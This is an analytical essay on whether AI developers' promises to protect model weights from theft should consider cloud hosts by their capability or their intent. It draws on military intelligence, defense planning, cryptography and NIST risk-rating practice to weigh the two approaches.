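# Capability or Intent: How AI Security Commitments Should Model Adversaries

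## What capability and intent mean in a threat assessment

A threat assessment is a judgment about who might damage or steal something of value, how they could do it and how likely they are to try. Governments make these judgments about foreign armies and terrorist groups, and companies make them about thieves and hackers. Developers of large AI models now publish promises to protect their models from theft by certain kinds of attacker, and they need a threat assessment to decide which kinds.

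Cloud companies make it difficult to choose between capability and intent when modeling adversaries. Many AI developers train and run their models on rented computers. The company that owns those computers controls the building, the hardware and often much of the software underneath the model, so it can reach the model more easily than almost any outsider. It may also sell competing AI models. But it earns money from hosting the developer, and it seems to have no wish to steal anything. Whether a promise of security against theft should cover theft by such a company became a practical question in 2025, with an argument over the cloud partners of the AI developer Anthropic.

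Analysts can consider the cloud company's capability, which is what it is able to do, or its intent, which is what it wants or has decided to do. Both terms come from military intelligence, where analysts have used them together for most of a century and still argue about which deserves more attention.

### Weights, commitments and partners

A thief would want the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that determines how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer's safeguards do not reliably work on a stolen copy, because the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer's monitoring and account bans do not apply on a machine it does not control.

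The developer also cannot undo the theft. Copied weights work without the developer's cooperation, so the developer cannot disable them the way a bank cancels a stolen card. The original stays where it was, so the developer may not notice the theft. Even if a court ordered a known thief to delete the file, nobody could be certain that no second copy existed. The stolen copy loses value only as newer models overtake it.

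A security commitment is a developer's public promise to protect its models from a stated set of attackers. The developer can describe those attackers in ordinary words or use an existing scale, such as the research institute RAND's classes of attacker.

Privileged partners are outside organizations whose business with the developer gives them access or leverage that other outsiders lack. Compute providers, the companies that own or run the machines, are the clearest example. A large investor may have no access to the servers, but it can ask for information or press for concessions when a stranger would be ignored. Whether a partner's staff count as "insiders" is unsettled. Bishop, Engle and colleagues observed in *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* that surveys of insider attacks often disagree about what an insider is, and that many never define the word. If a commitment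 mentions insiders without defining them, readers can't tell whether it covers a technician who works in the data center but is employed by the cloud company.

### Singer's formula

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer published *Threat Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*, a paper on the Cold War arms race that contained a short formula:

Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

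Singer was writing about disarmament. *The origin of threat assessment*, by Greenhough, explains that his formula implied that reducing either capability or intent to zero would remove the perceived threat, and that Singer proposed reducing capability by transferring weapons to United Nations custody. Greenhough adds that the Cold War threat eventually disappeared because the intent ended when the Soviet Union fell.

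The pairing of capability and intent is older than the formula. In *Rethinking Threat*, a thesis on how intelligence agencies judge danger, Vandepeer (2011) found it in a 1936 American book on combat intelligence, in British assessments of the Soviet Union from 1947, and in NSC-68, the 1950 paper that set out Cold War policy for President Truman. The British government still used the pairing in its 2009 security strategy, which said it foresaw no state with both the intent and the capability to threaten the independence of the UK mainland. Vandepeer cites one explanation for why the method has lasted, from the intelligence scholar Glen Segell, which is that new analysts can learn it quickly, and this helps agencies with high staff turnover.

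Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either factor is zero, however large the other is. Richard Betts, a political scientist whom Vandepeer quotes, illustrated this in 1998 with two pairs of countries. Britain and France had enough submarine missiles to burn down dozens of American cities, but American warning officers spent no time worrying about it because they knew that neither country intended to do so. Conversely, Betts thought that Libya or Iran might well attempt a nuclear attack if it could, but he saw no reason yet to worry that either could.

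Some writers add intent and capability instead of multiplying them. *Terörizm Kaynaklı Tehditlerde İstihbarat Kurumlarının Tehdit Değerlendirmesi* (Övet, 2020), a Turkish article on how agencies assess terrorism, cites a version by Joshua Sinai in which threat equals intent plus capability. On an invented scale from 0 to 10, France might score 10 for capability and 0 for intent. The product is 0, but the sum is 10 out of a possible 20, which would put a friendly nuclear power halfway up the scale. Vandepeer says that analysts do not really do this arithmetic and that the formula is a frame for thinking. Still, a cloud company that is a partner with no intent drops out of the assessment under multiplication but stays in under addition.

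Scoring an actor's intent as zero is also a much stronger claim than scoring it as low. Suppose the true score for intent is 0.1. Multiplying it by a capability of 1 gives 0.1, but multiplying it by a capability of 10 gives 1. The effect of an error in either score is therefore proportional to the other score. For a highly capable partner, the result depends mostly on whether its intent is truly zero or only small.

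Singer describes both factors as estimates, and people can agree on one while disputing the other. According to a comparison by Matthew Perl that Vandepeer cites, American and British analysts around 1950 agreed about Soviet capability but disagreed about Soviet intent. The Americans inferred intent from communist ideology, while the British weighed several kinds of evidence, including what the Soviet government had done.

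Övet reports the complaint that intent tends to drop out of the formula in practice, because governments assume the worst about each other's intentions, calculate from capability alone, and make each other increasingly insecure. Vandepeer objects that the formula presupposes a known actor. The Soviet Union was a known adversary in the Cold War, but in 2006 the head of MI5, the British domestic security service, said that the service and the police were dealing with around 200 groups or networks and over 1,600 identified people. A year later the next head said that MI5 believed a similar number of dangerous people remained unknown to it. Analysts cannot estimate the intentions of people they don't know about. This objection matters little when assessing a cloud company, which is named in the contract, but it does apply to the company's individual employees.

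### Access as a third factor

Singer's two factors, capability and intent, leave out the attacker's access to the target. This omission mattered little for the nuclear powers of the Cold War, since a long-range missile is itself a means of reaching the target. Access matters more for computer systems, because a mediocre technician with a badge can walk up to a machine that a brilliant hacker on another continent may be unable to break into.

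Security engineers included both capability and intent in their descriptions of attackers early on. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) characterizes adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance for risk. It matches those traits against a system's weak points to determine whether there is an actual threat, and advises designers to consider countermeasures only for attacks that fit some adversary's resources and objectives. Bruce Schneier's *Attack Trees*, an essay on mapping the possible routes of attack on a system, describes attackers by a similar list of skill, access, risk aversion and money.

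Intelligence writers have much the same idea, which they call opportunity, and some added it to the formula, so that threat equals intent times capability times opportunity. Vandepeer defines opportunity as a favorable time or occasion for an attacker in relation to a particular target. Other writers added vulnerability, meaning how open the target is to attack. Vandepeer treats vulnerability as a property of the target alone but holds that opportunity belongs to neither side, which makes it hard to assess. In its slides, MITRE (2021), an American nonprofit that does research for the government, instead assigns opportunity to the attacker, along with intent and capability. It assigns vulnerability to the defender, along with assets and countermeasures.

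Access is easier to assess for a cloud company than for a terrorist group. Terrorism analysts have to guess when a brief opportunity might arise, but a compute provider has standing access that is largely fixed by the contract and the system's design, and an engineer can inspect it. Access is also the factor the developer can change most, because the developer partly decides who holds which keys but doesn't control the partner's capability or intent. If capability, intent and access do multiply, zero access removes the threat as completely as zero intent.

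Adding factors has drawbacks. Vandepeer asks how many parameters are enough and when another one stops being useful, and Övet repeats the question. Övet also suspects that opportunity is little more than an attempt to express vulnerability mathematically. One of Vandepeer's examples shows that longer formulas can be unstable. Richard Pilch assessed the danger of bioterrorism in the United States as vulnerability times capability times intent. Pilch took vulnerability as given because the country is an open society, and held that analysts must assume intent because they cannot determine it. That left capability as the only factor to assess, and Pilch ended by asking whether threat simply equals capability.

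The case for stopping at access is practical, because access is where partners differ most from other possible thieves. A foreign intelligence service may have as much money and skill as a cloud company, but it does not start out in control of the server.

### Intent, incentive and appetite for risk

Intent is the vaguest of the terms. *From the Mind to the Feet* (Kuznar, Astorino-Courtois and Canna, 2011) is a collection of essays for the American military. Hriar Cabayan wrote in its foreword that nearly everyone agreed intent was essential, but that no coherent body of research on it existed. People use the word to mean at least four things, and a claim such as "the cloud company would never steal the model" can rest on any of them.

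Present intent is what an actor has decided or plans to do, which is hard to observe from outside. Rosato's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (International Security, 2015) argued that only a handful of people know a great power's plans for using force, and that they want to keep those plans secret and can lie if pressed. An actor's goals do not reliably reveal its plans either. Rosato pointed out that a state that wants only to be secure may plan to get there peacefully or by eliminating its rivals. A company that wants to lead the AI market likewise has several options, including copying a competitor's weights and renting computers to that competitor. It is unclear how far an argument about great powers applies to companies, since companies answer to courts, auditors and shareholders in ways that states do not.

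Rosato treats future intent as harder to assess than current intent. Even a correct reading of today's plans can go out of date when leaders are replaced or change their minds, or when the balance of power or the technology shifts. For a cloud company, the equivalents would be a new chief executive, a takeover, a falling-out with the developer or a government order.

An incentive is the balance of gains and losses that an actor would face from an attack. Outsiders can examine it even when they have no idea what the actor intends. Put crudely, a theft pays when

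G > p × L

where G is the gain from the theft, L the loss if the thief is caught and p the chance of being caught. Take invented figures: a gain of $1 billion and a loss of $20 billion. At a 10 percent chance of detection the expected loss is $2 billion and the theft does not pay. At 4 percent the expected loss is $800 million, and it does. Nothing in the sum settles what anyone will do. A company may stand to profit from a theft that its managers would never consider, and an employee with a grudge may go ahead with one that brings no profit at all.

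Willingness to bear risk is also a separate factor. Two actors can face the same gain, loss and odds, and only one of them will act. Schneier's example is organized crime, where the defender has to consider expensive attacks and attackers who are prepared to go to jail. A listed company with large customers and its own lawyers would presumably be more cautious at the same odds, but that is a judgment about its temperament, which needs different evidence from a judgment about its plans.

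### Warning, planning and promising

How much weight each factor deserves depends partly on what the assessment is for, and people use threat assessments for quite different purposes. *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (Lin, 2012) describes the general purpose as helping a possible target allocate resources before an attack and plan its response. In Lin's account, a good assessment covers the damage an attack would do, whether specific adversaries could carry it out, and how likely they are to do so.

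Warning is the most urgent kind of threat assessment. *(Re)defining Warning* (Proctor, 2023) found that American intelligence organizations have used the word inconsistently over time and among themselves. In the ordinary sense, a warning analyst tries to say that an attack is coming while there is still time to act. The adversary's weapons may have been in place for years, so what has changed is often its intent. Analysts should therefore understand adversaries' attitudes, history, culture and biases as well as their capabilities, according to the foreword to a handbook on warning from the Center for Strategic Intelligence Research. If their reading of an adversary's intentions looks wrong a day later, they can issue a new one.

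Planners of forces or defenses have to commit much earlier, because ships, bases and secure data centers take years to build. According to a 1971 Australian defense estimate that Vandepeer quotes, it was very unlikely that any Indonesian government would develop the capability or the intention to mount a serious attack on the Australian mainland within the decade, and Australia could expect several years' warning of any change. The expected warning made it safer to rely on the first judgment, because a country can put off building a defense if it will learn of the danger early enough to build it in time.

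That reasoning depends on how fast capability and intent can change. Lin writes that judgments about intent are generally less certain than judgments about capability, especially where a capability takes long to build, and that intent can change more quickly. But Lin doubts that capability changes as slowly for computer attacks. A factory produces similar tanks and improves them in small steps, whereas a programmer can in principle improve an attack program very quickly, and outsiders can't tell what the program does without taking it apart. A compute provider differs from both because it has access from the first day of the contract.

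When a developer publishes a security commitment, people who had no part in its threat assessment come to rely on it. Lin compares an inner-city family that fits dead-bolts and an alarm with a rural family that may not lock its doors at all. Each acts on its own view of the neighborhood and owes nobody an explanation. The developer, however, is telling customers, regulators and the public whom they need not worry about. They cannot see the evidence, so they have to rely on the wording, which stands until the developer changes it. If the developer trusts its cloud company and has left it out without saying so, a reader who takes "protected from theft" literally will believe in a protection that does not exist. If the commitment does cover the cloud company, it is false from the day it is published unless the developer has defenses that hold against the owner of the machine.

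## The case for planning against what adversaries can do

Defenses that hold against the owner of the machine have to hold whether or not the owner is friendly. Some military planners, and most cryptographers, think defenses in general should work this way. They decide how strong to make a defense by asking what an attacker could do, and they consider a belief in someone's good intentions too uncertain to rely on.

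Abbot Smith, a historian who worked in American intelligence, gave an early statement of the position in the CIA's in-house journal, *Studies in Intelligence* (1956). Smith wrote that predicting what a foreign nation will do rests partly on "divination, and luck". Saying what it can do still takes judgment, but "soothsaying is reduced to a minimum", and instructors can teach the method. The US Marine Corps draws the same distinction in *Intelligence Theory*, a chapter of its intelligence doctrine. Estimating capabilities is largely a matter of interpreting facts, but "Intentions exist only in the enemy's mind." An enemy commander may be hiding a plan or keeping several open. The commander may also be undecided, in which case there is no intention yet for a spy to discover.

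### Why the defender has to start early

The argument begins with how capability and intent change over time. An army needs factories, bases and trained crews, which take years to assemble and are hard to hide. Intent leaves no such trail, and a change of government can reverse it in a day. Defenses, meanwhile, are as slow to build as armies. Suppose a defense takes B years to build, and the defender can expect W years between the first clear sign of hostile intent and the attack. Waiting for the sign is safe only if

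W ≥ B

The Australian planners of 1971 thought they met this condition. A defender who expects little warning has to build before anyone looks hostile. There is no hostile plan to study at that stage, so the defender has to design against what others could do.

Britain between the world wars is the usual cautionary example. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* (2001) recounts that in 1919 the government decided to plan on the expectation of no major conflict for at least ten years, and cut its forces drastically. It kept the rule until late 1932, and seven years later Britain was at war. The original forecast was correct, since no major war came before 1929. The government's mistake was to keep renewing it, each time assuming that it still had ten years' notice.

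This argument's weak point, at least for computer attacks, is its claim that capability changes slowly and visibly. Lin points out that an analyst can count tanks as they leave the factory, but software costs nothing to copy, so counting copies reveals little. Counting an adversary's trained programmers doesn't help much either, because a few excellent ones matter more than many ordinary ones. Analysts who know this little tend to assume the worst, imagining an adversary who has every possible weapon and never makes a mistake, facing a defender who performs only averagely. Lin observes that on those assumptions an evenly matched adversary will always look superior. Capability estimates can also be badly wrong for ordinary weapons, as American estimates of Soviet missiles were around 1960.

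A compute provider is an easier case, because most of its power over a customer's model comes from its access to the machines, which an engineer can inspect.

### Whether intentions can be known

The case for planning against capability also assumes that outsiders can't read intent well enough to rely on it. Many scholars think a state can infer another state's secret plans from its politics or conduct. Rosato (2014) argued in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither is a reliable guide.

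Rosato's International Security brief reviews the signs a state might use to judge another's intentions. Shared ideology is a poor sign of peaceful intent, because in the First World War Germany fought four other great powers that Rosato counts as liberal. Buying defensive weapons proves little when states can't agree which weapons are defensive, as they found at the World Disarmament Conference of 1932. Joining international institutions is also weak evidence, because powerful states join and then break the rules. Past behavior is informative only if the same leader, with the same goals, still faces the same circumstances. An aggressor also has reason to look peaceful, and a peaceful state may act tough to deter attackers.

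Four scholars replied in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015). Two of them, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, had each spent years developing the opposite view, which depends on costly signals. A hostile state will promise peace as readily as a peaceful one, so the listener learns nothing from the promise. Disbanding several tank divisions is better evidence of peaceful intent, because a state that plans to invade its neighbor needs them. Such a signal is informative to the extent that a peaceful state is more likely to send it than a hostile one.

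Some invented numbers show how much such a signal can do. Say an observer thinks it equally likely that a state is peaceful or hostile. A peaceful state would disband the divisions 60 percent of the time and a hostile one 10 percent of the time. After seeing the cut, the observer should put the chance of peaceful intent at

0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.86

So the observer has learned a good deal, but a 14 percent chance of hostility remains. Rosato requires confidence, which the signal doesn't provide. Someone deciding where to send the next patrol may need only the odds, and should take the change into account. The signal is less useful to a planner whose defense must last twenty years, because it describes only the government that sent it, and a later one may differ. Rosato also replies that great powers rarely make deep cuts, since cuts may leave them vulnerable.

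The most convincing signals of intent are often surrenders of capability. A state that scraps its tanks signals something about its plans, but it also has fewer tanks, so a planner who counts only tanks would notice the change. Similarly, a cloud company that gives up the technical means to read a customer's memory provides better evidence of good faith than any statement from its chief executive, and an engineer who ignores intent can still record the change as a loss of capability.

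In a 2021 book, Rosato extended the argument to pairs of states that supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement around 1900. Rosato found that they still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. But this isn't evidence that their mistrust was justified, and Britain and the United States did not go to war.

### The Pentagon's turn to capabilities

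The largest attempt to plan by capability began in 2001. For about forty years the Pentagon had sized American forces against a "bounding threat", an enemy so demanding that forces able to defeat it could presumably handle anything else. Until the Cold War ended, that enemy was the Soviet Union. In the 1990s planners instead assumed two nearly simultaneous regional wars, against Iraq and North Korea, and specified the warning times and the forces on each side.

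The Pentagon dropped this approach in its September 2001 Quadrennial Defense Review, a strategy study that Congress requires every four years. GAO's *Quadrennial Defense Review* (2002), an assessment by Congress's audit office, describes the change as a shift from planning for specific adversaries and places to planning for a range of possible operations against unknown enemies. The Pentagon reasoned that nobody could know who would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the means an adversary might use.

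Much of the thinking came from the RAND analyst Paul Davis, in *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002). Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for "a wide range of modern-day challenges and circumstances", within a budget that forces choices. Planners would first list the conflicts they could plausibly face. Davis listed fifteen, from a North Korean invasion of the South to an American attack on drug lords. Planners would then identify a few hard tasks that recur across the conflicts and test possible forces against each task under widely varying conditions.

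One of these tasks was to stop an invading army within 100 kilometers, mainly from the air. Without needing to specify whose army it was, Davis and colleagues varied its speed between 35 and 70 kilometers a day, which gave the defenders about a day and a half to three days. They also varied how many armored vehicles the defenders had to destroy to halt it (1,000 or 3,000), how long enemy air defenses kept aircraft away (one day or five), and the number and effectiveness of the aircraft. The goal proved feasible but difficult, requiring, for instance, a slow invader, air defenses out of action within a day, and the equivalent of at least 100 F-16 fighters in place when the war began.

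In *Building a Contingency Menu*, Goss (2005) applied the method to terrorism by asking what the threat could do instead of who it was. Port defenders could then plan for a simultaneous attack by many small boats without knowing which group might launch one.

Critics thought this approach gave planners no way to tell when to stop buying weapons. Colonel Michael Pietrucha, in USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), complained that planners had invented a faceless enemy with no geography, objectives or weaknesses. Any advanced weapon could then look worthwhile, since somebody could always imagine conditions in which it would help. Pietrucha's example was the short-range stealth fighter, which suits Europe, with its many airfields, but not the Pacific, where long distances make range and payload much more important. Sharon Burke, a former Pentagon official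 whom Pietrucha quotes, summed up the doctrine as not knowing who the enemy was but wanting "really big weapons programs, anyway."

Davis had anticipated this charge and included a budget in the definition to avoid a "blank-check policy". Davis also called the usual contrast with threat-based planning a red herring, since both methods study threats, and thought the real fault of the old approach was that it focused too narrowly on one or two scenarios. *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), a National Academies committee report, agreed. *Bad Idea*, a 2017 commentary from the Washington research center CSIS, also agreed and called the debate largely false.

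This answers the complaint about the faceless enemy better than the complaint about money. Davis's method can rank purchases. In one made-up table, a $50 million package of small bombs is as effective as an extra $600 million squadron of F-22 fighters, so it clearly makes sense to buy the bombs first. Whether to buy the squadron afterwards depends on the size of the budget, which Davis says tends to follow a broad sense of how much danger the country is in. An article on the method, *Military capabilities and the strategic planning conundrum*, cites a 2002 study by Kendall that likewise found the method of little use in deciding the size of a force. GAO also found that the 2001 review itself had led to few specific decisions about forces and weapons.

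By 2009 the Pentagon was moving back toward planning against named countries. The Air & Space Forces Magazine editorial *Threats or Capabilities?* (2009) reported that Defense Secretary Robert Gates wanted forces for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries". The main reason was the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, for which the Army and Marines needed troops and equipment right away. Ralph Peters, a retired Army officer, compared the existing policy to buying flood insurance while the house is on fire. General James Mattis worried that the public would not pay to counter a threat that nobody would name.

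Later strategies continued in this direction. The United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy* describes the 2018 strategy as a turn toward great-power competition, with forces sized to fight one major power at a time, either China or Russia. *Trump Administration Releases 2026 National Defense Strategy* (McBrien, 2026) notes that the 2026 strategy has sections on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, the four countries Pietrucha had wanted planners to study. Even a named adversary with a large army does not automatically determine the size of American forces. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, a conventional war with Russia is not a major reason for force size in the 2026 strategy, which leaves Europe's defense mainly to Europeans.

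Capability planning did not necessarily fail. At Dick Cheney's 1989 Senate confirmation hearing for defense secretary, nobody mentioned Iraq, which invaded Kuwait the following year. The editorial credits the victory that followed partly to the F-117 stealth fighter, a product of weapons programs from the late 1970s, and argues from this for buying broadly useful weapons. Pietrucha draws nearly the opposite lesson, because the Army that won the war had trained and equipped itself to fight the Soviet Union in Europe. Both accounts are plausible. A force designed for one very strong enemy also worked against a weaker one that nobody had foreseen, which is what the bounding-threat method was supposed to achieve.

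### Attackers without motives

Cryptographers took this approach much further than the Pentagon, and most still follow it. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an essay on military ciphers that a cipher system should remain secure even after it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, the short secret that the users share, has to stay hidden. Armies lose equipment and clerks change sides, and an army can replace a key far more quickly than a whole system. Designers who follow Kerckhoffs's principle therefore assume that the attacker knows everything except the key, rather than estimating how likely an enemy is to have stolen the manual.

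In 1983 the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao gave the attacker a precise list of powers. Their attacker can read every message on a network, and can block, alter or forge messages. The attacker is also a legitimate user, with a key and the right to start conversations. The one thing the attacker can't do is break the encryption itself. Dolev and Yao say nothing about what the attacker wants or how much risk the attacker will accept. (Some later cryptographers did let motive back in, by defining a "covert adversary" who cheats only when detection is unlikely enough.)

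People can test a security claim in this form. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a procedure by which two users, Alice and Bob, could confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with Alice's number and a new one of his own, encrypted for Alice. Alice then sends Bob's number back to him. Only Alice could have read it, so Bob concludes that he is talking to her.

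In 1995 Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest user, Mallory, could fool Bob. Mallory waits for Alice to start an ordinary conversation with Mallory, then re-encrypts Alice's first message and sends it to Bob under Alice's name. Mallory cannot read Bob's reply, but can forward it to Alice, who thinks it came from Mallory. Alice decrypts it and returns the number Bob put in it to Mallory, who passes it on to Bob. Bob now believes that Mallory is Alice. Lowe proposed that Bob include his name in the reply, so that Alice would see a name other than Mallory's and stop.

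Finding the attack took seventeen years, but once Lowe had written it down, anyone could check it without establishing whether a real user had ever wanted to carry it out. If the procedure had been called secure only on the condition that every user was honest, Lowe's discovery would not have contradicted that claim, but the procedure would have been just as unsafe for anyone whose fellow users were dishonest. Mallory has a legitimate place in the system, as a cloud company does, and misuses it.

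An AI developer can make the same kind of claim about its weights, such as "a person with administrator rights on the host computer cannot copy the weights." It can test this claim by giving hired specialists those rights for a month. The claim is false if they get the weights out, but their failure wouldn't prove it true, because better specialists might still succeed. There is no comparable test for "our host has no wish to copy the weights." The first clear evidence against that claim would be a theft, which the developer might never notice.

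### Strong allies and impossible defenses

The capability rule has an awkward result if followed strictly. It puts the British and French missiles in Betts's example on the same list as Russian ones, and the company that rents out the computers on the same list as a hostile intelligence service. It then requires a defense against each, even if no one yet knows how to build one.

Even advocates of planning against capabilities do not apply the method strictly. Smith conceded that any important nation can do far more things than an estimate has room for, and that estimators leave out the ones they judge unlikely. Goss put the missile threat to the United States above zero, because of accidents and North Korean miscalculation, but below the combined arsenals of eight nuclear states, which included Britain, France and Israel. Goss's definition of the method covers "potentially hostile actors",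 and deciding who is potentially hostile requires at least a loose judgment about intent.

The comparison with allies is misleading in one respect, because a cloud company's access is easier to steal than an ally's weapons. A foreign spy would find it very hard to take control of a British missile submarine, so British goodwill makes British missiles safe. But a hacker who steals an administrator's password at a cloud company can use that administrator's access for their own purposes. The developer therefore has a reason to defend against what the host can do, even if it is right to trust the host. Doing so doesn't accuse the host of anything, just as a bank that requires two employees to open the vault isn't accusing either of them of theft.

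Where the rule calls for a defense that doesn't exist, the developer can either keep its most valuable models off other companies' machines or use those machines and say openly that its promise does not cover their owner. Davis accepted a similar gap for the Pentagon, which has to leave some dangers uncovered because its budget is limited. The developer may well decide that the owner's good behavior makes the remaining risk acceptable, but then it is relying on intent and should say so.

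The objection that unlikely attackers take up staff time is harder to answer. Security staff who spend a year protecting the weights from a friendly host can't spend that year on criminals who send the developer's employees fake login pages every week. Peters's burning house applies here too. To decide which attacker to deal with first, the developer needs some estimate of who is likely to try, as well as knowledge of what each could do.

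## The case for planning against what adversaries want

Governments routinely estimate who is likely to attack them and choose their allies accordingly. After 1945, most of Western Europe sided with the United States, the strongest state in the world, against the Soviet Union, which was weaker overall but had a large army in the middle of the continent. If strength were all that mattered, Western Europe would have allied against the United States.

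Balance-of-power theory, which holds that states join forces against the strongest, has trouble explaining choices like this. Stephen Walt, in *The origins of alliances* (1987), proposed that states instead balance against threats. He argued that the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how near it is, how well its forces are suited to attack, and how aggressive its intentions appear. Walt tested the theory on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and later on the alliances of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan, and found that threat explained them better than power alone.

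A state that trusts another may even be glad to see it grow stronger. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that after Hitler's rise, Britain and France each felt safer when the other added weapons.

Walt's theory describes what states do, which isn't always wise, and intentions are only one of its four factors. A cloud company that hosts a model is as close to it as anyone can be, and because it controls the machines, it is well placed to steal the model. Anyone who wants to leave the company out of a threat model has to show that its apparent good intentions outweigh the other factors.

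### Deciding what to defend first

The simplest argument for considering intent is that nobody can defend against everything at once. NIST, the US government's standards institute, advises organizations in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) to set priorities when they cannot deal with every risk in a reasonable time.

Suppose a developer has enough staff for only one of two projects this year. One would make it harder for criminals to trick employees out of their passwords, cutting the yearly chance that criminals steal the weights from 10 percent to 5 percent. The other would lock out the host, which could certainly copy the weights if it tried. If the developer puts the chance of the host trying this year at 0.1 percent, the password project removes fifty times as much risk.

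The developer doesn't need an accurate estimate of the chance that the host will try, because the password project comes first as long as that chance is below 5 percent. Rosato's objection that nobody can be confident about another's intentions therefore matters less here than it would if the decision depended on the exact figure.

The second project would also stop hackers with stolen host passwords, but the calculation leaves them out. The ranking doesn't determine whether the second project is worth doing next year, or what the developer may promise the public in the meantime.

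### Making an enemy of a friend

Planning for the worst can also create the hostility it is meant to guard against. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that its only possible use was against Britain. Jervis agrees that the fleet was meant for use against Britain, but says the British often overlooked the threat their own navy already posed to German trade and colonies.

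Jervis analyzes such situations with Rousseau's story of the stag hunt. The hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap a stag. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal, and those who stay behind get nothing. Take two hunters and some invented values: 4 for sharing the stag, 3 for catching a rabbit while the other waits, 2 if both chase rabbits, and 1 for waiting alone. If p is the chance that the other hunter stays, staying is the better choice when

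4p + 1(1 − p) > 3p + 2(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 1/2. Now suppose a hunter who waits alone will starve, and change that value from 1 to −5. Staying is then worthwhile only if p > 7/8. Both hunters still like the stag best, but each needs much more confidence in the other. Jervis makes the same point about states that are easy to destroy. It applies to AI developers as well, since they can't recall stolen weights, so the stag hunt partly supports planning against capability.

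According to Jervis, reacting quickly and harshly to another state's weapons does harm mainly through lost cooperation and a greater risk of needless conflict, rather than through the money spent on one's own weapons. If a developer treats its host as a thief, the host might share less about its own security problems or be slower to help when something breaks.

Treating an objection as evidence of guilt can make matters worse. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that no nation had cause to fear the NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression. The senator compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. By this reasoning, any country that objected to the treaty must have been planning aggression. A developer would make the same mistake if it took a host's complaints about intrusive audits as a sign that the host had something to hide.

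But this argument is much weaker for purely defensive measures than for weapons that can also be used to attack. Jervis notes that a person can put bars on the windows without alarming anyone except criminals, and that states can escape much of the security dilemma when defensive weapons differ from offensive ones. Encryption that prevents a host from reading the weights can't be used to attack the host. The host has more reason to resent measures that intrude on its own business, such as vetting its employees. Trusting too readily is also dangerous, as Britain found when it assumed Hitler's aims were limited.

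### Matching the defense to the thief

Knowing what attackers want also helps a defender choose how to stop them. Alarms may deter a spy who needs the theft to stay secret, but they won't deter a vandal who wants publicity. NIST says knowing an attacker's intent and targets helps an organization narrow the set of attacks it needs to consider.

Attackers also adapt to defenses, which NIST calls threat shifting. They may wait, choose a less protected target, spend more or change their method. How far they go depends partly on what they expect to gain. A burglar who wants any television will try the house next door, but one who wants a particular painting may come back better equipped. Someone who wants a particular AI model is more like the second burglar, and may try to steal the copy on the host's machines if the developer's offices are too well protected.

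Defending against everyone can weaken defenses against the people who do attack, because the same staff have to handle both. Suppose a security team can investigate 50 alerts a day and criminals set off 40, so the team can investigate them all. If it then adds alarms for everything the host's technicians do, it might get another 200 alerts a day, nearly all from routine maintenance. If it picked 50 of the 240 at random, it would investigate only about 8 of the 40 set off by criminals.

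This is a good reason not to watch everyone equally closely, but it doesn't apply to every broad defense. A rule that two people must approve any copying of the weights works against both a foreign spy and a dishonest technician, and covering both takes no more effort than covering one.

### How NIST rates intent

NIST builds intent into its method by rating adversaries on separate scales for capability, intent and targeting. Each scale has five levels, which users can also express as scores from 0 to 10. In shortened form, they are:

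| Rating (score) | Capability | Intent | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (10) | Very sophisticated and well funded; can keep up continuous, coordinated attacks | Wants to cripple or destroy a core activity; minds exposure of its methods only if that gets in the way | Persistently studies one organization, including its suppliers and partners |
| High (8) | Sophisticated, with significant resources; can coordinate several attacks | Wants to hinder critical parts of a core activity, now or later; very anxious to avoid detection | Persistently studies one organization, including its key employees |
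| Moderate (5) | Moderate skill and resources; can make several attacks | Wants particular sensitive information or control of computers; tries to avoid detection | Uses public information to pursue particular valuable targets |
| Low (2) | Limited skill and resources | Wants sensitive information or disruption; doesn't mind detection | Looks for easy targets within a valuable class |
| Very low (0) | Very limited skill and resources | Wants to disrupt or deface; doesn't mind detection | May have no particular target |

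The capability scale includes opportunity, so a host's access to the machines counts as capability. The intent scale combines what attackers want with how much they care about being detected, and it fits sabotage better than theft. A careful thief who wants only a copy of the weights rates as moderate, because the two higher levels describe attackers who want to damage or hinder the organization.

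The intent scale also has no level for an actor that doesn't want to attack, since even the lowest level describes a vandal. NIST's glossary defines an adversary as someone who carries out harmful activities or intends to. That would exclude a friendly partner, yet NIST's list of possible adversaries includes suppliers, partners and customers. NIST invites users to adapt the scales, and a developer assessing its host would probably need to.

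Suppose a foreign intelligence service is determined to steal a model that a friendly cloud company hosts. Both are highly capable, but the lowest rating for intent fits the cloud company best.

| Step | Intelligence service | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very high | Very high |
| Intent | Moderate | Very low |
| Targeting | Very high | Very low |
| Likelihood of trying | Very high | Very low |
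| Likelihood of causing harm if it tries | Very high | Very high |
| Overall likelihood | Very high | Low |
| Impact | Very high | Very high |
| Risk | Very high | Moderate |

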